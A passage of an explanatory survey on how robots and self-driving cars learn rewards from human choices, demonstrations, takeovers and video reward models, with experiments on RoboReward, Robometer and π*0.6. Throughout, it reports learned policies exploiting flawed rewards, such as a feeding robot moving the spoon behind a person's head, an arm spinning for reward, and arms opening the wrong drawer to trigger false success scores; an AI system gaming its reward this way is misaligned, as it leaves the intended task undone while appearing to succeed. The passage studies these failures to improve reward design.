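The cars still depend on recordings of human driving, though they never copy a human's path. Each car's goal is where the human's recording ended, and its speed limit is the human's top speed plus a margin. The careful setting does not penalize exceeding that limit. DrivoR also reintroduces PDMS at the end, when it proposes 64 paths and follows the one with the highest predicted PDMS.

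With this training, DrivoR reached an EPDMS of 50.1, compared with 48.3 when it imitated humans and 54.7 when it also had the SimScale data. In the HUGSIM simulator, this version's driving score of 38.5 was the highest of the three, but only just ahead of the SimScale version's.

The imitation model did better in two of HUGSIM's four groups of scenes. It scored 73.3 to the self-play model's 67.4 in the easiest group, and 32.5 to 21.6 in the most difficult, where other cars try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues watched the drives and found that the imitation model tended to drive fast, which happened to carry it past the attackers, while the self-play model gave way and often got stuck. Across all the scenes, the imitation model's average speed at collision was 5.3 metres per second, and the self-play model's was 2.0. If HUGSIM's score on the most difficult scenes became the reward,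 training would favour the faster driver.

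## What do rewards learned from human choices and demonstrations get wrong?

A reward for staying close to a human driver's path also rewards copying the driver's mistakes. Software can instead use people's demonstrations, or their choices between recorded attempts, to try to infer what they want, and then reward the robot for achieving it. Either way, the software has to assume something about how people's wishes lead to their behaviour, and an error in that assumption can end up in the reward.

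### From choices to rewards

In preference learning, a person watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. A reward model gives every step a reward, and R(A) and R(B) are the sums for the two clips. Most systems assume that the person picks A with probability

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

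Suppose a robot arm opens a drawer smoothly in clip A and jerks it open in clip B. If R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the formula predicts that people pick A 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Choices can identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for language models.

Choices also don't determine the scale of the reward, because the learned difference between two options depends on how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks A in 95% of such comparisons produces a difference of about 3 instead of 1, but may not care more about smoothness. A wrong scale is harmless unless the designer adds a handwritten term, such as a motor penalty, because the balance between that term and the learned reward is then arbitrary.

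The missing offset can do more damage. Adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 10 to the total reward of each of two ten-step clips, so the predicted choices stay the same. But when episodes can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy, as it did for the drawer.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that rewards learned under the standard formula performed catastrophically in grid tasks with early endings unless the learning method accounted for those endings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes one correction, which is to let clips run on after the episode has ended, with zero reward for each extra step. If the episode ends after four steps in one clip and is still going after ten in another, adding 1 to the reward for each step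 before the end raises the first clip's total by 4 and the second's by 10, so the predicted choice between them depends on the constant added.

Perfectly consistent choices may not show how much worse one outcome is than another. Knox's team considered a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so these rankings cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. Similarly, someone's consistent preference for a quick trip over a slow one, and a slow one over a crash, does not show how large the crash penalty should be.

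### Many rewards fit the same demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common assumptions about the demonstrator:

- Under optimality, the person always takes a best action.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q assumes the best behaviour afterwards. The larger β is, the rarer the mistakes.
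- Under maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

Even if the assumption is correct, many rewards can fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstration by someone who acts optimally. A person who opens a drawer slowly may be protecting the cups inside, sparing the handle or avoiding noise.

Under the Boltzmann and entropy assumptions, two rewards explain the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, or by both. These changes preserve the ranking of policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor and the physics stay the same.

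Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the same demonstrations can fit two reward functions that favour opposite actions when the physics changes. Suppose an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves and −1 for the matching moves to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second, so demonstrations on this floor fit both equally well. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the better direction is right under the first reward and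 left under the second.

### When the model of the person is wrong

People also make mistakes that the software does not account for. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions operators who steer a robot arm badly because they don't know the controls or how the arm moves. If an operator keeps overshooting a drawer handle, software that assumes skilled behaviour may infer that the operator wanted the gripper beyond it.

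Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each assumption tolerates. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates none. Assuming Boltzmann rationality still leads to the correct optimal policy if the person has some chance of taking any action but takes the best ones most often. This covers a driver who occasionally brakes too late, but not one who usually does, because that driver's most frequent action is a mistake. But to recover the full ranking of policies, only β may be wrong.

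The software must also assume how much the person discounts later rewards. For example, it might assume a discount factor of γ = 0.99 when the person's is 0.95. A reward that fits the person's behaviour under that assumption will fit equally well if we add 0.99x for entering a side road and subtract x one step later for leaving it, because the two changes cancel at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, they make the side road worth 0.04x more, or 4 points if x is 100. The altered reward fits the demonstrations for any x, so this gain can be arbitrarily large.

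Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward about as far from the true one as a typical unrelated reward. The same holds for small errors in the assumed physics. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error in the discount factor would lead to a similar reward.

This is a worst case, and it may require large rewards that cancel one another, as in the side-road example. It also matters less for imitation. If a robot trains on the inferred reward in the same environment and with the discount factor the software assumed, the errors cancel and the robot reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. Problems can arise when someone uses the reward elsewhere or reads it as a description of what the person wants.

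Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too have a negative theorem: for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But this person would have to deviate at exactly the recorded actions. Under milder conditions, they prove that

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

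Here D measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the assumed ones (the average KL divergence), and c measures how sharply an action's probability changes with the reward's parameters. A better model of the person therefore gives a better guarantee. The main condition is roughly that once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong's team found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. But in their experiments with grid tasks and a lunar lander, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward, with either simulated biases or human demonstrations.

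Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in parameters, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for opening a drawer are almost equal as numbers but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that Hong's analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. The second objection explains much of the disagreement, because Skalse and Abate's examples are different rewards that fit equally well. Hong's bound is most useful when a reward has a few known terms with unknown weights. It is of little use for a large network, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same reward.

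### Do people judge the outcome or the decisions?

The preference formula assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. Knox's team doubts this and gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts safe but is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, the car starts heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

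They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results and there is no discount,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the return from a state under the best policy. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward in clip | V(end) | Regret |
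|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The standard formula predicts that 99% of people pick the car that is about to crash. With regret in place of reward, it predicts that nearly everyone picks the escape.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each step. Before comparing clips, participants learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

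The regret model predicted people's choices better than the reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57% and 54%.

The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 choices, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with 180 or more, rewards learned under both models always did. The researchers had selected some of the pairs specifically to help the reward model, and without those pairs it led to worse driving than random movement.

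This evidence comes from one small grid whose rules the participants had just learned. To judge by regret, people need some idea of what the best action would have been, which they may not have when watching an unfamiliar robot. Knox's team also suspects that people can judge either way, and that training or how the questions are designed can influence which they do.

### Using regret as if it were reward

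*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that if people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by reward, its reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s) under the best policy, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

Using the exact optimal advantage as a robot's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because it amounts to potential-based shaping with the optimal value function V as the potential. It also makes learning easier, since each reward immediately shows whether the action was right.

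However, errors in a learned advantage can give loops a positive or negative return, which again makes a robot avoid or seek the end of the episode. The researchers compared two uses of the learned advantage in 1,080 runs on small grids: training on it as a reward, and taking the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from the loops' returns. Treating the advantage as a reward is therefore usually a mild mistake, which may help explain why the standard formula works as well as it does.

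The mistake can still matter when a robot moves to a new setting. The advantage of pulling a handle depends on the drawer opening that way, while a reward for having the drawer open would still be correct for a drawer that opens with a push.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A reward model can also predict choices well by relying on a feature that accompanies success in the training data without causing it. This error is called causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning.

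In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They recorded a skilled policy with varying amounts of random movement mixed in, and used each task's true reward to decide which recording in a pair was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of other recordings. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

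| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so weak learners can't explain these failures. In feeding, for example, the learned reward gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

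The feeding robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to give higher rewards for smaller signed distances to the mouth. Signed distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Moving the spoon from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to the mouth reduces the signed distance from 10 to 0, which correctly raises the reward. But moving it to 10 centimetres behind the mouth reduces the signed distance to −10, which raises the reward further, even though the absolute distance is still 10. The two measures agree on every recording in which the spoon stays in front of the mouth, so more test comparisons between such recordings would not reveal the error.

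The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The recorded arms never spun very fast, but the trained arm did, so even the small weight produced a large reward. Accuracy on new recordings was a poor guide because those recordings, unlike the policy's behaviour, resembled the training data.

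Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the model needs the spoon's position. Leaving out a necessary feature can do more harm than keeping unnecessary ones. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4.0% when the model received no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited information succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the policy did not need information about the food.

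Policies got worse when Tien and colleagues added several kinds of noise to the choices, including flipping 10% of them at random, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

Soft-TAC, the 2026 training loss that gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, addresses wrong labels but not causal confusion. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with correct labels and in the limit where Soft-TAC matches the ranking score exactly, a reward is optimal if and only if it orders every recorded pair correctly. A reward for signed distance would therefore be optimal if it ordered every recorded pair correctly. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, however, Soft-TAC reproduced people's preferred driving styles more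 distinctly than the standard loss did.

Tien's comparisons came from a formula, and the researchers collected them all before training the policies. A person who saw the spoon go behind the head could reject that clip, and the reward model could learn from that choice. But someone has to notice the behaviour first, and a real machine may have to carry it out before anyone does.

### Takeovers and corrections

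Companies that test self-driving cars can also use safety drivers' takeovers as human judgements. A takeover is closer to a judgement of regret, meaning how far the car's decisions fall short of the best available ones, than of the reward earned during the clip. The driver usually acts before any damage occurs, so the recording is like a clip that ends with the car still heading for a wall, and software that looks only for damage would find nothing wrong with it.

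A reward based on driver takeovers misses dangers that drivers don't notice. Suppose a car can pass a parked truck in two ways. Swinging wide looks alarming, so drivers take over once in 20 passes, though it would cause a collision only once in 100,000. Staying close looks calm, so drivers take over only once in 1,000 passes, but a hidden cyclist makes a collision ten times as likely as when swinging wide. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty per pass is 0.05 for swinging wide and 0.001 for staying close, so the car learns to stay close even though it is more dangerous.

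A takeover also doesn't show what would have happened without it. The car might have braked by itself a moment later. Nervous drivers intervene more often than relaxed ones, and some takeovers have nothing to do with the car's driving, such as those at the end of a test route. If the driver reacts one second after a mistake and the car makes ten decisions a second, the penalty arrives ten decisions late. A car that stays parked gives nobody a reason to take over, so the reward needs a separate term for making progress.

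When an operator corrects a robot arm, the recording shows both the rejected movement and a better one. Software can treat the two as clips A and B in the preference formula. But if the operator doesn't correct a movement, it may have been good, or the operator may have missed the error or thought it too small to correct. Recordings also often don't show why the operator made a correction. If an operator moves the gripper left to avoid a cup, and the cup is on the right in every recording, the reward model may learn that left is better.

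## How do reward models trained on robot video work, and does accuracy help?

Human choices and corrections take time because somebody has to watch the robot. A robot arm may make a hundred attempts in an hour of practice, and each one needs a score. Several research groups have therefore trained reward models to score a video of each attempt against the written instruction. Ideally, one model would work for any robot and any task without new human labels.

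### From success classifiers to general models

The simplest reward model of this kind is a success classifier. Engineers collect images of finished and unfinished attempts at one task and train a network to estimate the probability that an image shows a finished one. A threshold on this probability gives a yes-or-no reward. However, every new task needs new images and a new classifier. *Robometer* adds that small models trained for one task tend to overfit to the look of that task's scene.

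Other early methods compared the robot's camera image with a goal. *Dream2Reward* (2026) gives the example of LIV, which learned from videos without recorded actions to estimate how close an image is to a goal described in words. Later, engineers tried general vision-language models without training them as reward models. TOPReward gives such a model the video and the question of whether the attempt completes the task, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL has a model estimate the progress in each frame, but shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just raise its estimate with each one.

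Neither TOPReward nor GVL was reliable on new robots and scenes. *Robometer* tested how well they ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect ranking). TOPReward scored 0.13 and GVL 0.19. Most models trained further on robot videos did better, with RoboReward and Robo-Dopamine scoring between 0.45 and 0.50.

### Why recordings of success are not enough

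People record most robot data for imitation learning, so the recordings mainly show tasks done well. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. If every training video deserves the top score, a reward model can get every label right by always giving that score, without using the video or the instruction.

Scoring each frame does not solve this problem. Frame t of a successful video with T frames is usually labeled with progress t/T, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. In these videos, the drawer opens and the arm moves along its usual path as time passes, so a network can predict the labels from the arm's path alone. It will then give high scores to an arm that makes the right movement with nothing in its gripper. The same kind of causal confusion sent the feeding robot's spoon behind the person's head.

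Elapsed time is also an inconsistent measure of progress. Suppose that in two ten-second videos, one operator takes six seconds to line up the gripper with the handle and another takes two. The same picture of a gripper at the handle then gets a label of 0.6 in one video and 0.2 in the other. *Yuheng* (2026) therefore replaces elapsed time with labels based on the meaning of each stage, and compares the robot's video with reference images of the task.

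### RoboReward: failures made from successes

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model that watches a whole attempt and gives it one score at the end:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- 4: only one minor requirement is unmet.
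- 5: the final state meets every requirement.

They created failures from successful videos in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video gets partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, and a 1 for an instruction to clean the pot. One language model described the video and planned instructions for the scores from 1 to 4, a second wrote them out, and the first then rejected any instruction that did not match its intended score. Second, they kept the instruction and cut the video short, for example before a drawer has opened.

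Neither method produces examples of a robot fumbling a task, such as when its gripper slips off a handle. A video paired with a new instruction shows a robot skilfully doing something else, and a shortened video shows a good attempt that stops early. For fumbled attempts, the researchers relied on RoboArena, a collection of real-world tests in which human evaluators scored robot policies. Its 7,337 examples, out of 45,072 in the training set, all came from one type of robot.

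Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, so a lower number is better. The table shows the results of training the smaller of their two models, which has 4 billion parameters, without some of the artificial failures.

| Training data | Error, all test videos | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
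| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error but made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The researchers take this as a sign that RoboArena covers too few robots and scenes to teach a general model. But they also made the failures in the rest of the test set by relabelling and shortening, although a person checked every example. The table therefore shows that artificial failures help a model recognise other artificial failures on many robots, but not how much they help with real failures on those robots.

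The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest overall error of 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. Accuracy varied widely with the robot and scene. The larger RoboReward model's average error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

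### Robometer: progress, success and comparisons

Robometer, from March 2026, scores every frame. It starts from the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model as the smaller RoboReward, but its training data include more than a million videos. It has three outputs, each with its own training loss, and training minimises the sum of the three:

- The progress output learns the label t/T on successful videos.
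- The success output learns to give 1 once the task is complete and 0 before that.
- The comparison output receives two videos and learns which one carries out the instruction better.

The comparison loss makes failed attempts usable for training. It is hard to say whether an arm that lifted a cup and dropped it made 30% or 60% progress, but it clearly did worse than an arm that put the cup on the shelf. The researchers could therefore pair failures with successes without new human labels. They cut every video down to eight frames so that its length could not indicate which attempt was better.

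They also paired videos of different tasks. The video that doesn't match the instruction is labeled the worse of the two, and its progress label is 0 in every frame, however well the robot performs the other task. They made a third type of pair by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the arm opens a drawer over frames 1 to 5 and the altered video then runs back to frame 3, the drawer starts to close and the progress labels fall from 5/8 to 3/8. A network that only tracks elapsed time gets these labels wrong.

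In an experiment with simulated robots, *Robometer* measured the effects of the comparison loss and the failed attempts separately. "Frame order" is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, and "ranking" is Kendall's tau for attempts of different quality.

| Training | Frame order | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, successes only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons added | 0.90 | 0.74 |
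| Comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The first model tracked progress through successful videos almost perfectly but was the worst at telling good attempts from bad ones. A high frame-order score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will detect failed attempts. On real robots that were new to the model, the full training recipe produced a ranking score of 0.64. Removing the backwards videos lowered the score to 0.48, the largest drop from removing any one type of pair.

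The comparison output processes both videos together, while the standard preference formula scores each video separately. Switching to the standard formula lowered the ranking score on the new robots from 0.64 to 0.33.

### Value models that count the remaining steps

A network trained on robot video can also predict future return. Physical Intelligence uses such a value model to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model it first described in November 2025. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a person labels each finished attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. In a successful attempt, the return from any step is therefore the negative of the number of steps remaining.

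The value model learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. The difference between two predictions shows whether the movements between them helped. Over N steps, the advantage is

A = (rewards over the N steps) + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the value model predicts that a robot needs 200 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the new prediction is 190, the advantage is −50 − 190 + 200 = −40.

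The policy trains on movements both above and below an advantage threshold. Its input includes the words "Advantage: positive" for movements above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. If a human operator takes over to correct the robot, the correction is labeled positive whatever the value model predicts. When the robot works on its own, the input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that went with those words in training.

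This method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The value model's errors are easier to correct than a reward model's because people still decide what counts as success. If the value model overrates shirts that look neat but have the collar underneath, people label attempts that end this way as failures, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. However, people must label the attempts and reset the scene.

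Good value estimates were also not enough. Amin and colleagues trained a robot with an older method, using the same data and the same kind of advantages. This method imitates actions more strongly when their advantage is high. The robot succeeded at a reasonable rate but worked much more slowly.

### The evidence that accuracy helps

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models train better robots. They used three simulated manipulation tasks in which the simulator provides the correct score. They saved copies of a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each copy's error on new recordings, and trained policies with each. The reward models' accuracy correlated with the policies' final success at 0.83.

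The form of the reward also mattered. Policies learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the simulator's yes-or-no reward, but they did clearly worse with a learned yes-or-no reward. Sparsity can't explain the difference, because the simulator's yes-or-no reward worked well. The network's mistakes probably did more damage when its only possible outputs were yes and no. When the outcome is uncertain, a progress model can score a nearly open drawer as a 4, but a yes-or-no model has to give it either the full reward or none.

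The researchers then trained a real arm on two tasks, with at least about 90 attempts per training run. Neither setting was in the reward models' training data. The table shows success rates over 20 test attempts.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person's judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
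| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini is consistent with its lower error on the benchmark. But with only two reward models, their order on a task would match their order on the benchmark half the time by chance. The samples are also small. The gap between 50% and 75% is five attempts out of 20, which could be chance too.

Gemini made mistakes that a person could easily see. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the toy monkey was still hanging above the towel. When the researchers had it describe the video of the missed handle, it recognised the objects and the likely intention but wrongly described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling.

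*Robometer* adds evidence from two other simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies learned fastest with the version of the reward model that ranked attempts best, which was trained on comparisons and failures.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

A reward model can rank attempts correctly and still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for language models trained with policy gradients, which make outputs with above-average reward more likely. The paper defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Learning speed also depends on reward variance, which is how widely rewards differ among the outputs the current policy is likely to produce.

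Suppose a robot's attempts end equally often with the drawer closed, slightly open or half open. One reward model scores these outcomes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the outcomes correctly, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time that is proportional to 1/variance^(1/3), so the limit is about 12 times as high for the second model. Multiplying all the second model's scores by 40 would help, unless it already uses the rest of its scale for outcomes that the robot almost never produces.

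They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model can still work if it gives a high reward to one very good output and separates it clearly from the likely ones. The same reward model may suit one starting policy and not another. These proofs don't cover the methods that trained the robot arms, but they give a reason to measure the gap between scores as well as their order. Robometer's training widened this gap. On new robots, its final scores for successes and failures differed by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.08 for the version trained only on progress labels.

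### Forty-five false positives

A reward model's mistakes can do extra harm when the model also decides when an attempt ends. *Robometer* tested this with a real robot arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. The arm practised for about 40 minutes with each reward model, including the smaller RoboReward, and an attempt ended as soon as the model detected success.

| | RoboReward | Robometer |
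|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected successes | 6 | 18 |
| False positives | 45 | 0 |
| Success rate before practice | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate after practice | 55% | 85% |

Fewer than one in eight of the successes that RoboReward reported were real. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm moved an object other than the bowl. The rest of the reward increased the incentive to trigger this mistake. The arm lost 1 point for every step before success, and the reward model's score of up to 1 only partly offset that loss. A false positive after 60 steps therefore let the arm avoid the penalties for up to 180 more steps.

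In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often scored the first step as a success when the corn had fallen beside the pot, so the system moved on to the lid. After practice with RoboReward, the arm dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the rate rose to 70%.

The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage. Its developers designed it to score a finished attempt once, but here it had to judge attempts repeatedly while they were in progress, which gave it more chances to be wrong. If a model wrongly reports success in 2% of checks, and the errors are independent, 30 checks produce at least one false positive in about 45% of failed attempts. The larger RoboReward model might also have done better.

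Despite its zero, Robometer does accept some failures. In a separate test on 100 recorded attempts at seven tasks, it caught 77% of failures on average, but only 54% when the task was to fold a towel. It also wrongly flagged 30% of successes as failures. Because it works from images, it can detect a weak grip or too much force only once the result is visible.

The first task also shows that false positives don't always prevent learning. With 45 false positives and only six correct detections, the arm still improved from 20% to 55%.

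### What an average error can hide

A different RoboReward model does better on each research team's test. The first column shows the average error on Lee's benchmark (lower is better), and the second shows the ranking score on the new robots in *Robometer* (higher is better).

| Model | Error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.50 |
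| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The larger RoboReward model has the lowest error of the three but the worst ranking score. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on which videos the test includes and which mistakes it counts.

An average also doesn't show where the errors are. An average error of 0.67 on a five-point scale could mean that most scores are slightly off, or that the model scores five out of six videos exactly right and gives the sixth, a complete failure, a 5 instead of a 1.

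A reward model with a tiny average error can still lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a test set has 1,000 videos of an arm that should open the top drawer, but in five of them it opens the bottom drawer instead. The model scores the other 995 correctly but gives each of these five a score of 5 instead of 1. Its average error is 5 × 4/1,000 = 0.02, far lower than that of any model on Lee's benchmark.

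Suppose the arm succeeds in 95% of its attempts to open the bottom drawer and 60% of its attempts to open the top one, and an attempt that opens neither scores 1. Trying for the bottom drawer then has an average score of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8, and trying for the top one 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The best policy under this reward model therefore always tries for the bottom drawer and never follows the instruction. On that policy's attempts, the same model's average error is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, because 95% of them contain the mistake that made up 0.5% of the test.

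This is compatible with the correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues compared copies of one reward model at different stages of training. More training probably reduced its errors on most kinds of attempt at once, so among these copies, lower average error should go with better policies. In the drawer example, a single model's remaining errors all favour one behaviour. Tien's reaching arm was another such case. It usually failed even though its reward model was highly accurate on new recordings.

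The learning method may also have strengthened the correlation. Both teams trained their real arms with DSRL, and Lee and colleagues also used it in simulation. DSRL leaves the original policy unchanged and learns only which random numbers to feed into it. The arm can therefore make only movements that the original policy, which was trained on demonstrations, can already produce. Tien's arm, by contrast, could fold up and spin, which none of the recordings showed.

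Limiting the arm in this way does not remove mistakes it could already make. One of the original policy's mistakes in the bowl task was moving the wrong object, so the arm needed no new skill to get undeserved top scores from RoboReward. For that arm, the reward model's error on videos of the original policy's own failures would have been more useful than its average error on a benchmark.

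## Why can a robot improve at its task and at the wrong task together?

In the bowl experiment, RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm moved the wrong object, while Robometer reported no false successes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer can make the same mistake. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward. The arm got better at opening the middle drawer but also opened the upper drawer by mistake more often.

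In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction doesn't name, so the requested task stays undone. Two common checks would have missed this failure, because Robometer usually scored successes higher than failures and the arm's success rate rose during training.

### Two tasks and a control

In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. In the stacking task, the arm should put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and it is a wrong-object failure if the arm puts a decoy cube there instead. The decoy is either blue or a slightly different red. The remaining failed attempts count as "other failures", and most accomplish little.

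The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements by refining them in several steps. It first learned from demonstrations, and the researchers then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts per training run.

In most runs, the reward was a single number given at the end of each attempt. With Robometer, it was the model's estimate of the probability that the task was complete in the last of eight video frames. With the larger RoboReward model, it was the model's score from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the control runs for the drawer, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 millimetres and capped at 1. The simulator provided this measurement directly, so opening the upper drawer could not raise the reward. The researchers also used the simulator's data to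 count successes and failures, so a reward model's mistakes could not distort the counts.

### More successes and more mistakes

Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
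| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

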